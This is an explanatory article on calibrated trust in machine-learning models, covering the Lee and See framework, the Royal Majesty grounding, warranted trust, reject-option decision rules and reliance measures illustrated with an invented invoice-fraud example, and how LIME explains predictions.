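# Calibrated trust in machine-learning models: knowing when to rely on a model, and what interpretability adds

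## What is calibrated trust, and why is more trust not the goal?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can do. The idea comes from research on automation, where engineers and psychologists studied why pilots, sailors and factory operators sometimes relied on machines that led them into accidents and at other times refused to use machines that worked. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the idea because people now face a similar decision about when to act on a statistical model's output.

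A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers give a learning algorithm many examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The trained model can then make predictions for new X-rays. To estimate its accuracy, developers hold back some labelled examples, run the model on them and measure the share it gets right, called test accuracy. This is a reliable estimate for a particular hospital only to the extent that the hospital's patients and scanners resemble those behind the test examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use, and it can lower accuracy without any sign on the screen.

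### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain of the outcome and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the system or following its output. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do the job.

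Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The reverse also happens. Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* followed workers through the computerisation of several workplaces, including three paper mills. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the change left some operators dependent on a machine they did not trust.

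Researchers often lose the distinction between trust and reliance in experiments. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise studies for measuring calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people go along with an AI's predictions. Such a count records behaviour but is weak evidence of the attitude behind it, since a person may follow advice because they are in a hurry or have no alternative.

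### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See plot a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's trustworthiness, or capability, on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is what they call distrust, which may lead to disuse. They took the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), where misuse means relying on automation too much and disuse means rejecting what it can do. AI researchers now more often write about over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

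Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in its accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated enough to interrupt the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot could not detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship began to drift off its track.

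The receiver's display showed the abbreviations for the new mode, but no officer registered them. The officers seem to have relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own position estimate disagreed. After the failure the two agreed almost exactly, because both now came from the same speed and heading data. An independent radio navigation system was working on the bridge, but the second officer did not consult it, and he did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected lights. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. The Board found that the error had gone unnoticed for more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24). No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated features first in its finding of probable cause, followed by poor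 training and faults in the design of the bridge system.

High trust in the receiver was about right while its antenna was connected, because it gave positions accurate to within 100 metres. Its capability collapsed within an hour of departure, but the officers' trust stayed the same.

Lee and See illustrate the opposite error with Zuboff's paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of having them. These operators were used to checking the pulp at first hand and now had to work from figures on a screen. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, an essay on Zuboff's book, quotes its description of operators' "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One worker in the book explained that you have to know what a number means before you can learn to trust the technology. Other operators, the Monitor's review adds, came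 to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. A campaign to raise trust would have helped the first group and harmed the second.

The diagram also fits into a line of algebra. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while a person uses an AI system, writes the gap at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

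where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust and $M_t$ an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. Trust counts as well calibrated while the gap stays within a tolerance $\tau$, that is, while $|\Delta_t| \leq \tau$. A gap above $\tau$ is overtrust and a gap below $-\tau$ is undertrust, and designers should choose a smaller $\tau$ where the risks are higher. The subtraction makes sense only if someone can put an attitude and an ability on the same scale, which is not a small thing to ask. But it does show why more trust cannot be the aim in general: raising $H_t$ closes the gap only for a person who trusted the system too little to begin with. For anyone else it opens the gap further.

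### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A single point on the diagram is too coarse to describe trust in most real systems. Lee and See use three measures of how appropriate a person's trust is. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. A radiologist who expects a model to be right nine times in ten has calibrated trust if it is right that often. (Probability calibration is the agreement between a model's own stated confidence and how often it is right, which is a different concept.) Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor if a clinic's staff trust a model that is right on 95 scans in 100 almost the same as one that is right on 70.

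Trust can be specific to a system's functions or to the time and circumstances in which it is used. Functional specificity is high when trust varies with the system's separate functions, as when a lawyer lets a language model tidy a draft but looks up every case it cites. Temporal specificity, which the officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked, is high when trust varies with changes over time and circumstance, as when doctors grow warier of a model when their hospital replaces its scanners.

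Without the other two, calibrated trust can still be wrong for particular kinds of cases. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. It is right on 98 per cent of the 800 routine scans, but on only 58 per cent of the 200 scans from patients with an unusual condition. A doctor who trusts every reading as 90 per cent accurate is perfectly calibrated about the model as a whole, but trusts it slightly too little on the routine scans and far too much on the unusual ones, where it makes 84 of its 100 errors.

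### Performance, process and purpose

To trust a model this selectively, a person needs information about it, which Lee and See sort into three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Test accuracy is information about performance. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A hospital that runs a model for adult X-rays on children has a purpose problem, however good the model's record. Interpretability research tries to let people follow how a model gets from input to output, so it provides information about process.

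Lee and See do not rank process above the other bases of trust. They think trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one, partly because people reason from one basis to another. For example, people can infer a sound mechanism from a good record, or use what they know about the mechanism to guess how the system will perform.

For Lee and See, trust matters most where automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and it replaces supervision that has become impractical. This fits poorly with the claim that people must understand a model before they can trust it properly. Someone who fully understood a system and could check each of its outputs would have little need to trust it. So where trust is needed, interpretability can offer only partial understanding, and its value depends on whether that understanding helps people better judge when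 to trust the model.

### Trust in what, and caused by what?

Lee and See treat functional specificity as a matter of degree. One person may trust each function of a system separately, while another's trust reflects the system as a whole. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make specificity part of the definition. They argue that people always trust an AI model to do something specific, which they call a contract, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. Being correct on a certain kind of scan, treating people of different races equally well, and protecting patients' privacy are separate contracts, and a model may keep the first but break the second. A contract also includes its context. A model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with features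 that were rare there, although the task looks the same to the person using it.

A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this respect and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A person who perceives no risk is therefore not trusting the model. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust.

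Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface as an example. A well-funded project can usually pay for both a good model and a polished interface, so the two tend to occur together, though neither causes the other. A user who trusts the predictions because the interface looks professional would trust a much worse model behind the same interface just as much, so that trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a real case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

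Trust based on a handsome screen can do no harm for years. If the model happens to be good, the user's trust may match its capability exactly, placing it on Lee and See's diagonal, and so be calibrated but unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers use "calibrated" for what they call warranted, but their own definition separates a level of trust that is right from one that is right for the right reason. The difference shows when the system changes. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* are an intermediate case. They knew that brief GPS interruptions set off the alarm and made the radar map jump, and they discounted the positions when this happened, but their trust responded to no other loss of capability. Warrant therefore comes in degrees, and Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to measure it. Researchers would measure people's trust, change the model by handicapping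 it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure the trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted. They call warranted trust intrinsic when it is caused by the model's observable reasoning and extrinsic when it is caused by its observable behaviour.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. "Calibrated trust", "warranted trust" and "appropriate reliance" were often used interchangeably. Benk and Sokol raise a more fundamental objection: comparing trust with trustworthiness requires knowing which outputs were correct, and for many decisions nobody does. In their example, a tool correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter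 from a storm, slips and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but length was not the only thing that mattered in choosing a path. Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as a useful aim for well-defined problems, but object to it as a general standard for decisions made with AI. That seems right, and it is a reason to state the contract narrowly.

### When distrust is the right result

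Papers on explainable AI often justify the work as a way to increase users' trust, but a rise in trust alone is not evidence of a benefit. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on trust calibration and excludes studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation. Unless researchers also know how capable the system is, they cannot tell whether the explanation brought people's trust closer to the system's capability or further from it.

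Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that explanation should aim to make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a model that deserves it, or increase distrust in a model that does not, always with respect to a stated contract. They call the last of these warranted distrust and count it as an outcome that developers should want. Lee and See use "distrust" differently, for the error of trusting a capable system too little. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people handle the false statements that language models produce, calls that error "undertrust", so "distrust" can refer to a judgement that may be sound.

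Warranted distrust attaches to a particular contract, so a person can distrust a model in one respect and still use it in others. A loan officer who learns that a credit-scoring model is unreliable for applicants with short borrowing histories can review those files by hand and keep using the model for everyone else.

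## What does it mean to know when a model's output should be relied on?

The loan officer who reviews the files of applicants with short credit histories by hand judges that the credit-scoring model is good enough to use, but that its output for those applicants is not good enough to act on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes these two judgements as trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use, and trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on that one output.

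A model can be unfit for wider use even when most of its individual predictions are right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the held-out posts correctly. But it relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject, so using it anywhere else would have been a mistake. The credit-scoring model, by contrast, is usable but makes some predictions that nobody should act on.

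Test accuracy measures how often a model is right across many cases, but a user has to decide whether to rely on it in a single case. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks what people mean when they say they need interpretability in order to trust a model. If trust is only confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But trust can also mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which examples the model gets right as well as how many. Handing over control is not expected to make results worse if the model makes its mistakes where people make theirs, but if it tends to fail on cases that people get right, there may always be a benefit to keeping a person in charge.

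### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is right only half the time on a yes/no task, no better than a coin flip. The model is more likely to be right on some kinds of case than on others, and an explanation of its behaviour reveals this pattern. A person who knows the pattern can trust the model on particular cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and not really on its general performance.

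Suppose a model recommends approving or rejecting 1,000 loan applicants, half with long borrowing histories and half with short ones. It is right on 450 of the 500 long histories and 50 of the 500 short ones, so its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. A loan officer who knows the model's accuracy for each group can follow it for the long histories, do the opposite for the short ones, and get 900 decisions right.

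The officer doesn't need to look inside the model for any of this. A table of test results broken down by length of borrowing history would work just as well, and Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated probabilities can have the same effect.

### What the pattern is worth

Real models are seldom so lopsided. For example, an accounts clerk might use a model's verdicts to help decide whether each of 1,000 doubtful invoices is genuine or fraudulent. Most of the invoices come from suppliers the company has used for years. The rest come from new suppliers, which were rare in the model's training data. The numbers in this example are invented.

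| Invoices | Number | Model right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar suppliers | 800 | 760 | 680 |
| New suppliers | 200 | 120 | 170 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 850 |

A clerk who follows the model for familiar suppliers and uses their own judgement for new ones gets 760 + 170 = 930 right. That is 50 fewer mistakes than the model makes alone, although neither the model nor the clerk has become better at spotting fraud. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss this gain and tell the clerk to follow the model every time.

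The entire gain depends on the model making errors at different rates in the two groups. If the model were right on 88 per cent of each group, it would still get 880 right in total, but it would beat the clerk on both. Switching to the clerk's judgement for the new suppliers would then give 704 + 170 = 874 correct, six fewer than always relying on the model. Being able to tell which invoices were unusual would no longer help the clerk decide when to rely on it.

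Clerks rarely have so clean a dividing line. Suppose this one has to go by a warning sign, perhaps an odd letterhead or a strange-looking explanation of the model's verdict. The sign appears on 150 of the 200 new-supplier invoices and also on 80 of the 800 familiar ones, and the clerk takes over wherever it appears. If the sign is unrelated, within each group, to who is right, the expected number of correct decisions is

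$$0.85 \times 150 + 0.60 \times 50 + 0.85 \times 80 + 0.95 \times 720 = 909.5$$

or about 910. The clerk keeps roughly three-fifths of the gain from perfect sorting.

Each new-supplier invoice that the clerk takes over adds 0.25 of a correct answer on average, and each familiar one subtracts 0.10. The sign therefore helps only if it picks out fewer than 2.5 familiar invoices for every new one. A sign that appeared at random would pick out four, and the clerk would do worse than by always following the model. Likewise, an explanation that raises doubts about some of the model's wrong outputs doesn't help if it raises too many doubts about the right ones.

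### When to follow and when to check

If acting on either judgement costs the same, a person should follow the model when its chance of being right on this case, $p$, is higher than their own chance of being right unaided, $a$. The clerk's switching fits this rule, since $p$ is 0.95 and $a$ is 0.85 for a familiar supplier, while $p$ is 0.60 and $a$ is still 0.85 for a new one.

There is often a further option, which is to check. Suppose that a wrong decision costs the company 50, a phone call to the supplier costs 2, and the call always finds the error if there is one. Following the model without checking has an expected loss of $(1-p) \times 50$, so the call is worth making when

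$$(1-p) \times 50 > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.96$$

A clerk who thinks the model's verdict is 95 per cent likely to be right should still pick up the phone.

Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on classifiers that can decline to answer. The classifier should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of handing the case over as a fraction of the cost of an error, here 2/50. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds the condition that handing over must cost more than a correct answer and less than a wrong one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require an exact value of $p$. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the clerk only needs to judge correctly whether the model's reliability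 is above the threshold.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, cover the more usual situation, in which a person's own work takes effort and can still go wrong. A rational person accepts the model's output when

$$p \geq a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of solving the task oneself and $1+\beta$ is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. If effort is free, this reduces to comparing $p$ with $a$. With a perfect check, a cost of 2 and a difference of 50, it gives 0.96 again. If the clerk's review costs 2 but is right only 85 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.81, because a poor check is less worth making. The formula assumes that people know $p$, and Bansal and colleagues get it from the model's own stated confidence, which they take to be accurate.

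They conclude that people can do better with a less accurate model, because if they ignore a model wherever its confidence is low, its accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. For example, a second invoice model might be right on 776 familiar invoices but only 90 new ones. It would get 866 right on its own, compared with the original's 880. But if a clerk handled the new suppliers' invoices, the clerk and model together would get 946 right instead of 930.

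Evidence that developers can exploit this is mixed. Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of the person and model together. On hospital data for predicting deaths, a linear classifier lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and gained 0.066 in expected payoff. On this payoff scale, accepting a correct recommendation is worth 1 and working out the right answer oneself is worth 0.5. But expected payoff depends on the classifier's own probabilities. When the researchers scored the decisions by actual outcomes, the payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765.

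The $p$ in these rules is the chance that the model is right given everything the person knows, including the person's own opinion. If the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the model's within each group, the two disagree about 148 familiar invoices, and the model is right on 114 of them, or 77 per cent, compared with its usual 95 per cent. When they agree about a familiar invoice, they are right 99 per cent of the time. A clerk who applied the 0.96 threshold to the group averages would phone about every invoice, making 1,000 calls at a cost of 2,000. A clerk who forms an opinion first can skip the call when the model agrees about a familiar supplier. That leaves 348 calls, costing 696, and six undetected mistakes, costing 300, for a total of 996, not counting the effort of forming the opinion.

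### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Most experiments follow this last clerk's procedure, in which a person answers, sees the model's advice and can then change the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The experimenters then calculate an over-reliance rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that people accept, and an under-reliance rate, the share of its right outputs that people reject. The table applies these and other measures to three ways the clerk could handle the invoices, again assuming unrelated mistakes.

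| Clerk's policy | Right out of 1,000 | Agreement with model | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 880 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ignore the model | 850 | 77% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow it for familiar suppliers only | 930 | 91% | 43% | 2% | 86% | 67% |

The middle row shows that the simpler measures can count coincidence as reliance. A clerk who never looks at the model still agrees with it 77 per cent of the time. This clerk also has an over-reliance rate of 15 per cent, because the clerk happens to make the same mistake on 18 of the 120 invoices the model gets wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how skewed data affect reliance, therefore treats reliance as undefined whenever the person's initial answer matches the model's.

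The last two columns use measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to deal with this. Among cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the model's answer. Among cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, points out that the percentage of correct advice followed cannot separate good judgement from cases where the person already agreed with the model. The clerk who ignores the model never switches, and so scores 0 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second. The clerk who switches by supplier takes the model's correct advice in 114 of 132 cases and resists its wrong advice in 68 of 102.

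The two numbers should be kept separate because a combined score can rise when only one of them improves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but had no statistically significant effect on how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without).

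For tasks with a numerical answer, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's figure. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the model's 140 and settles on 130 has moved three-quarters of the way. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that most of these measures assume a single output that is either right or wrong. But a long answer from a language model can be partly right, and its user may adopt one paragraph and discard the next.

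### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The best policy in the table still has an over-reliance rate of 43 per cent, mostly because of the 40 familiar invoices on which the model is wrong. The clerk could not identify these, and following the model was the right decision given what they knew. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance partly for this kind of reason. That definition records only whether the person accepted advice that proved wrong, so it treats a case where person and model were about equally likely to be right the same as one where the person was far more likely to be right.

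Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they side with the model when the two disagree. They compare the person's results with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the better of the person alone and the model alone, which is 880 in the invoice example. The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve with the same information about each case, which is 930 if the clerk can learn nothing beyond the type of supplier. A person can fall short of the benchmark by siding with the model too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by siding with it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

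The difference is easy to miss in an average. The ideal clerk sides with the model in 148 of the 234 disagreements. A clerk who sides with it equally often, but picks the occasions at random, gets about 869 invoices right and would have done better to follow the model every time. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a well-known experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, but that nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Lee and See would call this a problem of resolution, and raising or lowering everyone's trust by the same amount would not fix it.

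Researchers can also use the baseline to test, more crudely, whether the person and model together do better than either would alone. A clerk who gets 870 right with the model's help has improved on their own 850, but the company would have done better using the model alone. The test is fair only if combining the two could improve the results. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining them.

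### Predicting what the model will do

Other measures test a person's understanding of the model rather than their decisions. Researchers show someone an input, ask them to predict the model's output, and score the prediction. They call this simulatability. Lipton uses the same word for a stricter property of the model, that a person given the input and the model's parameters could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model meets that standard automatically, and a large decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

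Jacovi and colleagues recommend the guessing version as a proxy because they think the purpose of trust is to let people anticipate what a model will do, though they add that it does not show that trust exists. The clerk also needs to predict whether a verdict is right, not just what it will be. If the clerk discovers that the model marks every invoice above £10,000 as fraudulent, they can predict its verdict on all of them, but they still have to know something about large invoices to tell which verdicts to reject.

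### Changing the model to see whether trust follows

None of these scores shows why people rely on a model as they do. To investigate this, Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for warranted trust in which researchers measure trust, alter the model and measure trust again. Suppose an engineer degrades the invoice model so that it gets only 60 of the 200 new-supplier invoices right instead of 120, but leaves the screen unchanged. If the clerk's trust is warranted and specific, it should fall for new suppliers and stay the same for familiar ones. If it falls for both, the clerk is responding to the model's reliability but not distinguishing between the two groups. If it doesn't fall at all, either the trust came from something other than the model's reliability or the clerk had no chance to notice the change. Experimenters therefore have to let participants see outcomes or reasoning that would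 reveal the change.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe one experiment that gave participants systems with 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability, and another in which reliability dropped from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then zero. They caution that trust can move in the right direction and still be at the wrong level. Someone who barely trusts a nearly perfect system, and trusts a perfect one slightly more, has responded correctly to the improvement but still trusts both far too little.

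### Why not just ask people whether they trust the model?

Nearly 40 per cent of the papers in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues measured trust only by self-report, while about 26 per cent used behaviour and nearly 20 per cent used both. With a questionnaire, researchers can ask about the attitude itself. But a score of five out of seven does not show which outputs a person would act on, whether they could predict the model's next output, or whether they and the model perform better together than apart. Researchers also cannot compare that score directly with a model's record of, say, 880 correct answers out of 1,000. A questionnaire can supply the before and after readings for the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, but a single reading cannot separate warranted trust from unwarranted trust.

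Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study that recorded how often people agreed with an AI and how often they switched to its answer, and asked them to rate their trust in it. The ratings did not match the behaviour, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording what people do.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the quality of the predictions varied between sets. The set a person saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their scores on a general 30-item trust questionnaire. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but these three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93,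 so participants may not have distinguished clearly between them.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because trust requires perceived risk. People are not depending on the model if they can see the answer for themselves or if nothing bad follows from a mistake. To show how common the problem is, the researchers sorted the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for interpretability research on text, by how much effort each task takes and how serious an error would be. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust. One of these asks the reader to work out from a long article on a clinical trial whether a treatment had an effect.

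Experimenters can add some risk with money. Ventura and colleagues offered a £1.50 bonus to the tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy. The bonus gave people a reason to pay attention, but they had much less at stake than a patient deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole.

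## How is understanding a model supposed to show when to trust it?

The invoice clerk could decide when to rely on the model because someone had counted its errors separately for familiar and new suppliers. But cases can usually be divided in many ways, and often nobody has counted errors for the division that turns out to matter. A common argument for interpretability research is that even without such counts, people can work out where a model will go wrong if they can see how it reaches its answers. Papers often state this argument in a single sentence, but it has five steps.

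1. A model's test score leaves out some of what matters when people use it.
2. Where the model goes wrong depends on how it reaches its answers.
3. An explanation shows people how it reaches them.
4. People can recognise bad reasoning, because they already know something about the subject.
5. They then rely on the model less where its reasoning is bad and more where it is good.

### What each step needs

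Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when the metric that developers optimise does not match the real effects of using the model. Some goals, such as making legal and ethical hiring decisions, are hard to turn into a number. Conditions also change. For example, people can improve their credit score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before, without becoming better able to repay. A score that predicted repayment well for past borrowers may therefore predict it less well for future ones.

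The data can also conceal the mismatch. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome a model had to predict. A model that used the ID would also do well on held-out patients, because their records contained the same accidental correlation. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same spurious cues as the training data, so high scores overstate how well a model will do elsewhere. But this argument for understanding the model applies only when nobody has measured the gap between its test accuracy and its accuracy in use. A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own scans can find out how much accuracy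 the model has lost there without knowing how it works.

Understanding a model helps much more with errors that come from a flawed method than with errors that come from missing information. A model that relies on patient IDs will fail on patients from outside the dataset, and anyone who knew about the IDs could predict this. The clerk's model, however, got 40 of the 800 invoices from familiar suppliers wrong. If the paperwork for those 40 contained no sign of the right answer, the model may have treated them just as it treated the 760 it got right, and even a perfect account of its reasoning would not separate the two groups.

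An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes, and the person relying on the model has to understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. That is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges researchers to replace post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, with models that are interpretable by design.

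Recognising bad reasoning takes knowledge that the explanation does not supply. A doctor who sees a pneumonia model treat asthma as a sign of low risk will suspect a mistake, but someone with no medical training may not. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about a small decision tree for a specialist task, where a layperson can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches are sensible. Sometimes very little knowledge is enough, since almost anyone can see that a model should not classify a text by counting its commas.

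Prior knowledge can also mislead, since a model may be right for reasons that people do not expect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes how researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human grandmasters and could be taught to them. A player who dismissed every unfamiliar reason would have rejected good moves. A familiar reason is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can attend to the lesion in a photograph and still misclassify it. Explanations are therefore probably better at exposing bad models than at certifying good ones.

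Finally, people have to act on what they learn, and do so in the right cases. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it changes decisions, including when users trust an output and when they override it. They acknowledge that, on the existing evidence, explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

### Trust in the reasoning and trust in the record

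Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust intrinsic and give two conditions for it. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior expectations of good reasoning. An explanation alone meets neither condition. Even an accurate, easily understood explanation gives the user no reason to trust the model more or less if it concerns something they have no expectations about.

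Jacovi and colleagues compare extrinsic trust, which is based on a model's behaviour, to trusting a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses. They see intrinsic trust as more like trusting a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respected studies. They describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation, which may draw on a set of test cases, the model's record in use or an expert's opinion. This trust is warranted only if the model is trustworthy and the evaluation is too, so that a model that can't do the job could not pass.

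The expert's opinion connects the two kinds of trust. A radiologist who examines a model's reasoning and finds it sound can give patients a reason to trust the model, even if they never see that reasoning. The argument for interpretability therefore requires only that somebody understands the model and that others have good grounds for believing that person.

Someone who accepts extrinsic trust can agree with most of the five steps and still doubt that interpretability is necessary. The disagreement is largely about how often evaluations miss flaws that inspecting the model's reasoning would catch.

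### How LIME explains a prediction

The best-known method built on the argument is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is model-agnostic because it uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. It is local because it describes how the classifier behaves near one case.

To explain why a classifier labelled a post as being about atheism, LIME makes many copies of the post with words deleted at random. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability that comes back. It then fits a simple linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, to predict those probabilities from the words that remain. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The user sees the words with the largest weights. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is the simple model $g$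 that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x), \qquad g \in G$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $G$ is the set of simple models to choose from, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of words. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model imitates the classifier near $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \left( f(z) - g(z') \right)^2$$

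Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of words it still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives a post containing the words "Posting", "Host" and "belief" a 0.90 probability of being about atheism. The probability is 0.50 without "Posting", 0.70 without "Host", 0.88 without "belief", and 0.30 without both "Posting" and "Host". A linear model that starts from 0.28 and adds 0.40 for "Posting", 0.20 for "Host" and 0.02 for "belief" fits all of these exactly. Those weights show that the classifier reacted almost entirely to words from the message header.

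LIME's linear model does not always fit exactly. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.90 if a post contains either "Posting" or "Host" and 0.30 if it contains neither. If the post contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so a method that deleted only one word at a time would find neither important. LIME also deletes several words at once, so it picks out both words, but its explanation misdescribes how they combine. If the four possible versions of the post count equally, the best linear model gives each word a weight of 0.30, but it is wrong by 0.15 on every version, and for the full post it predicts an impossible probability of 1.05. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this lack of fit and reporting it to the user.

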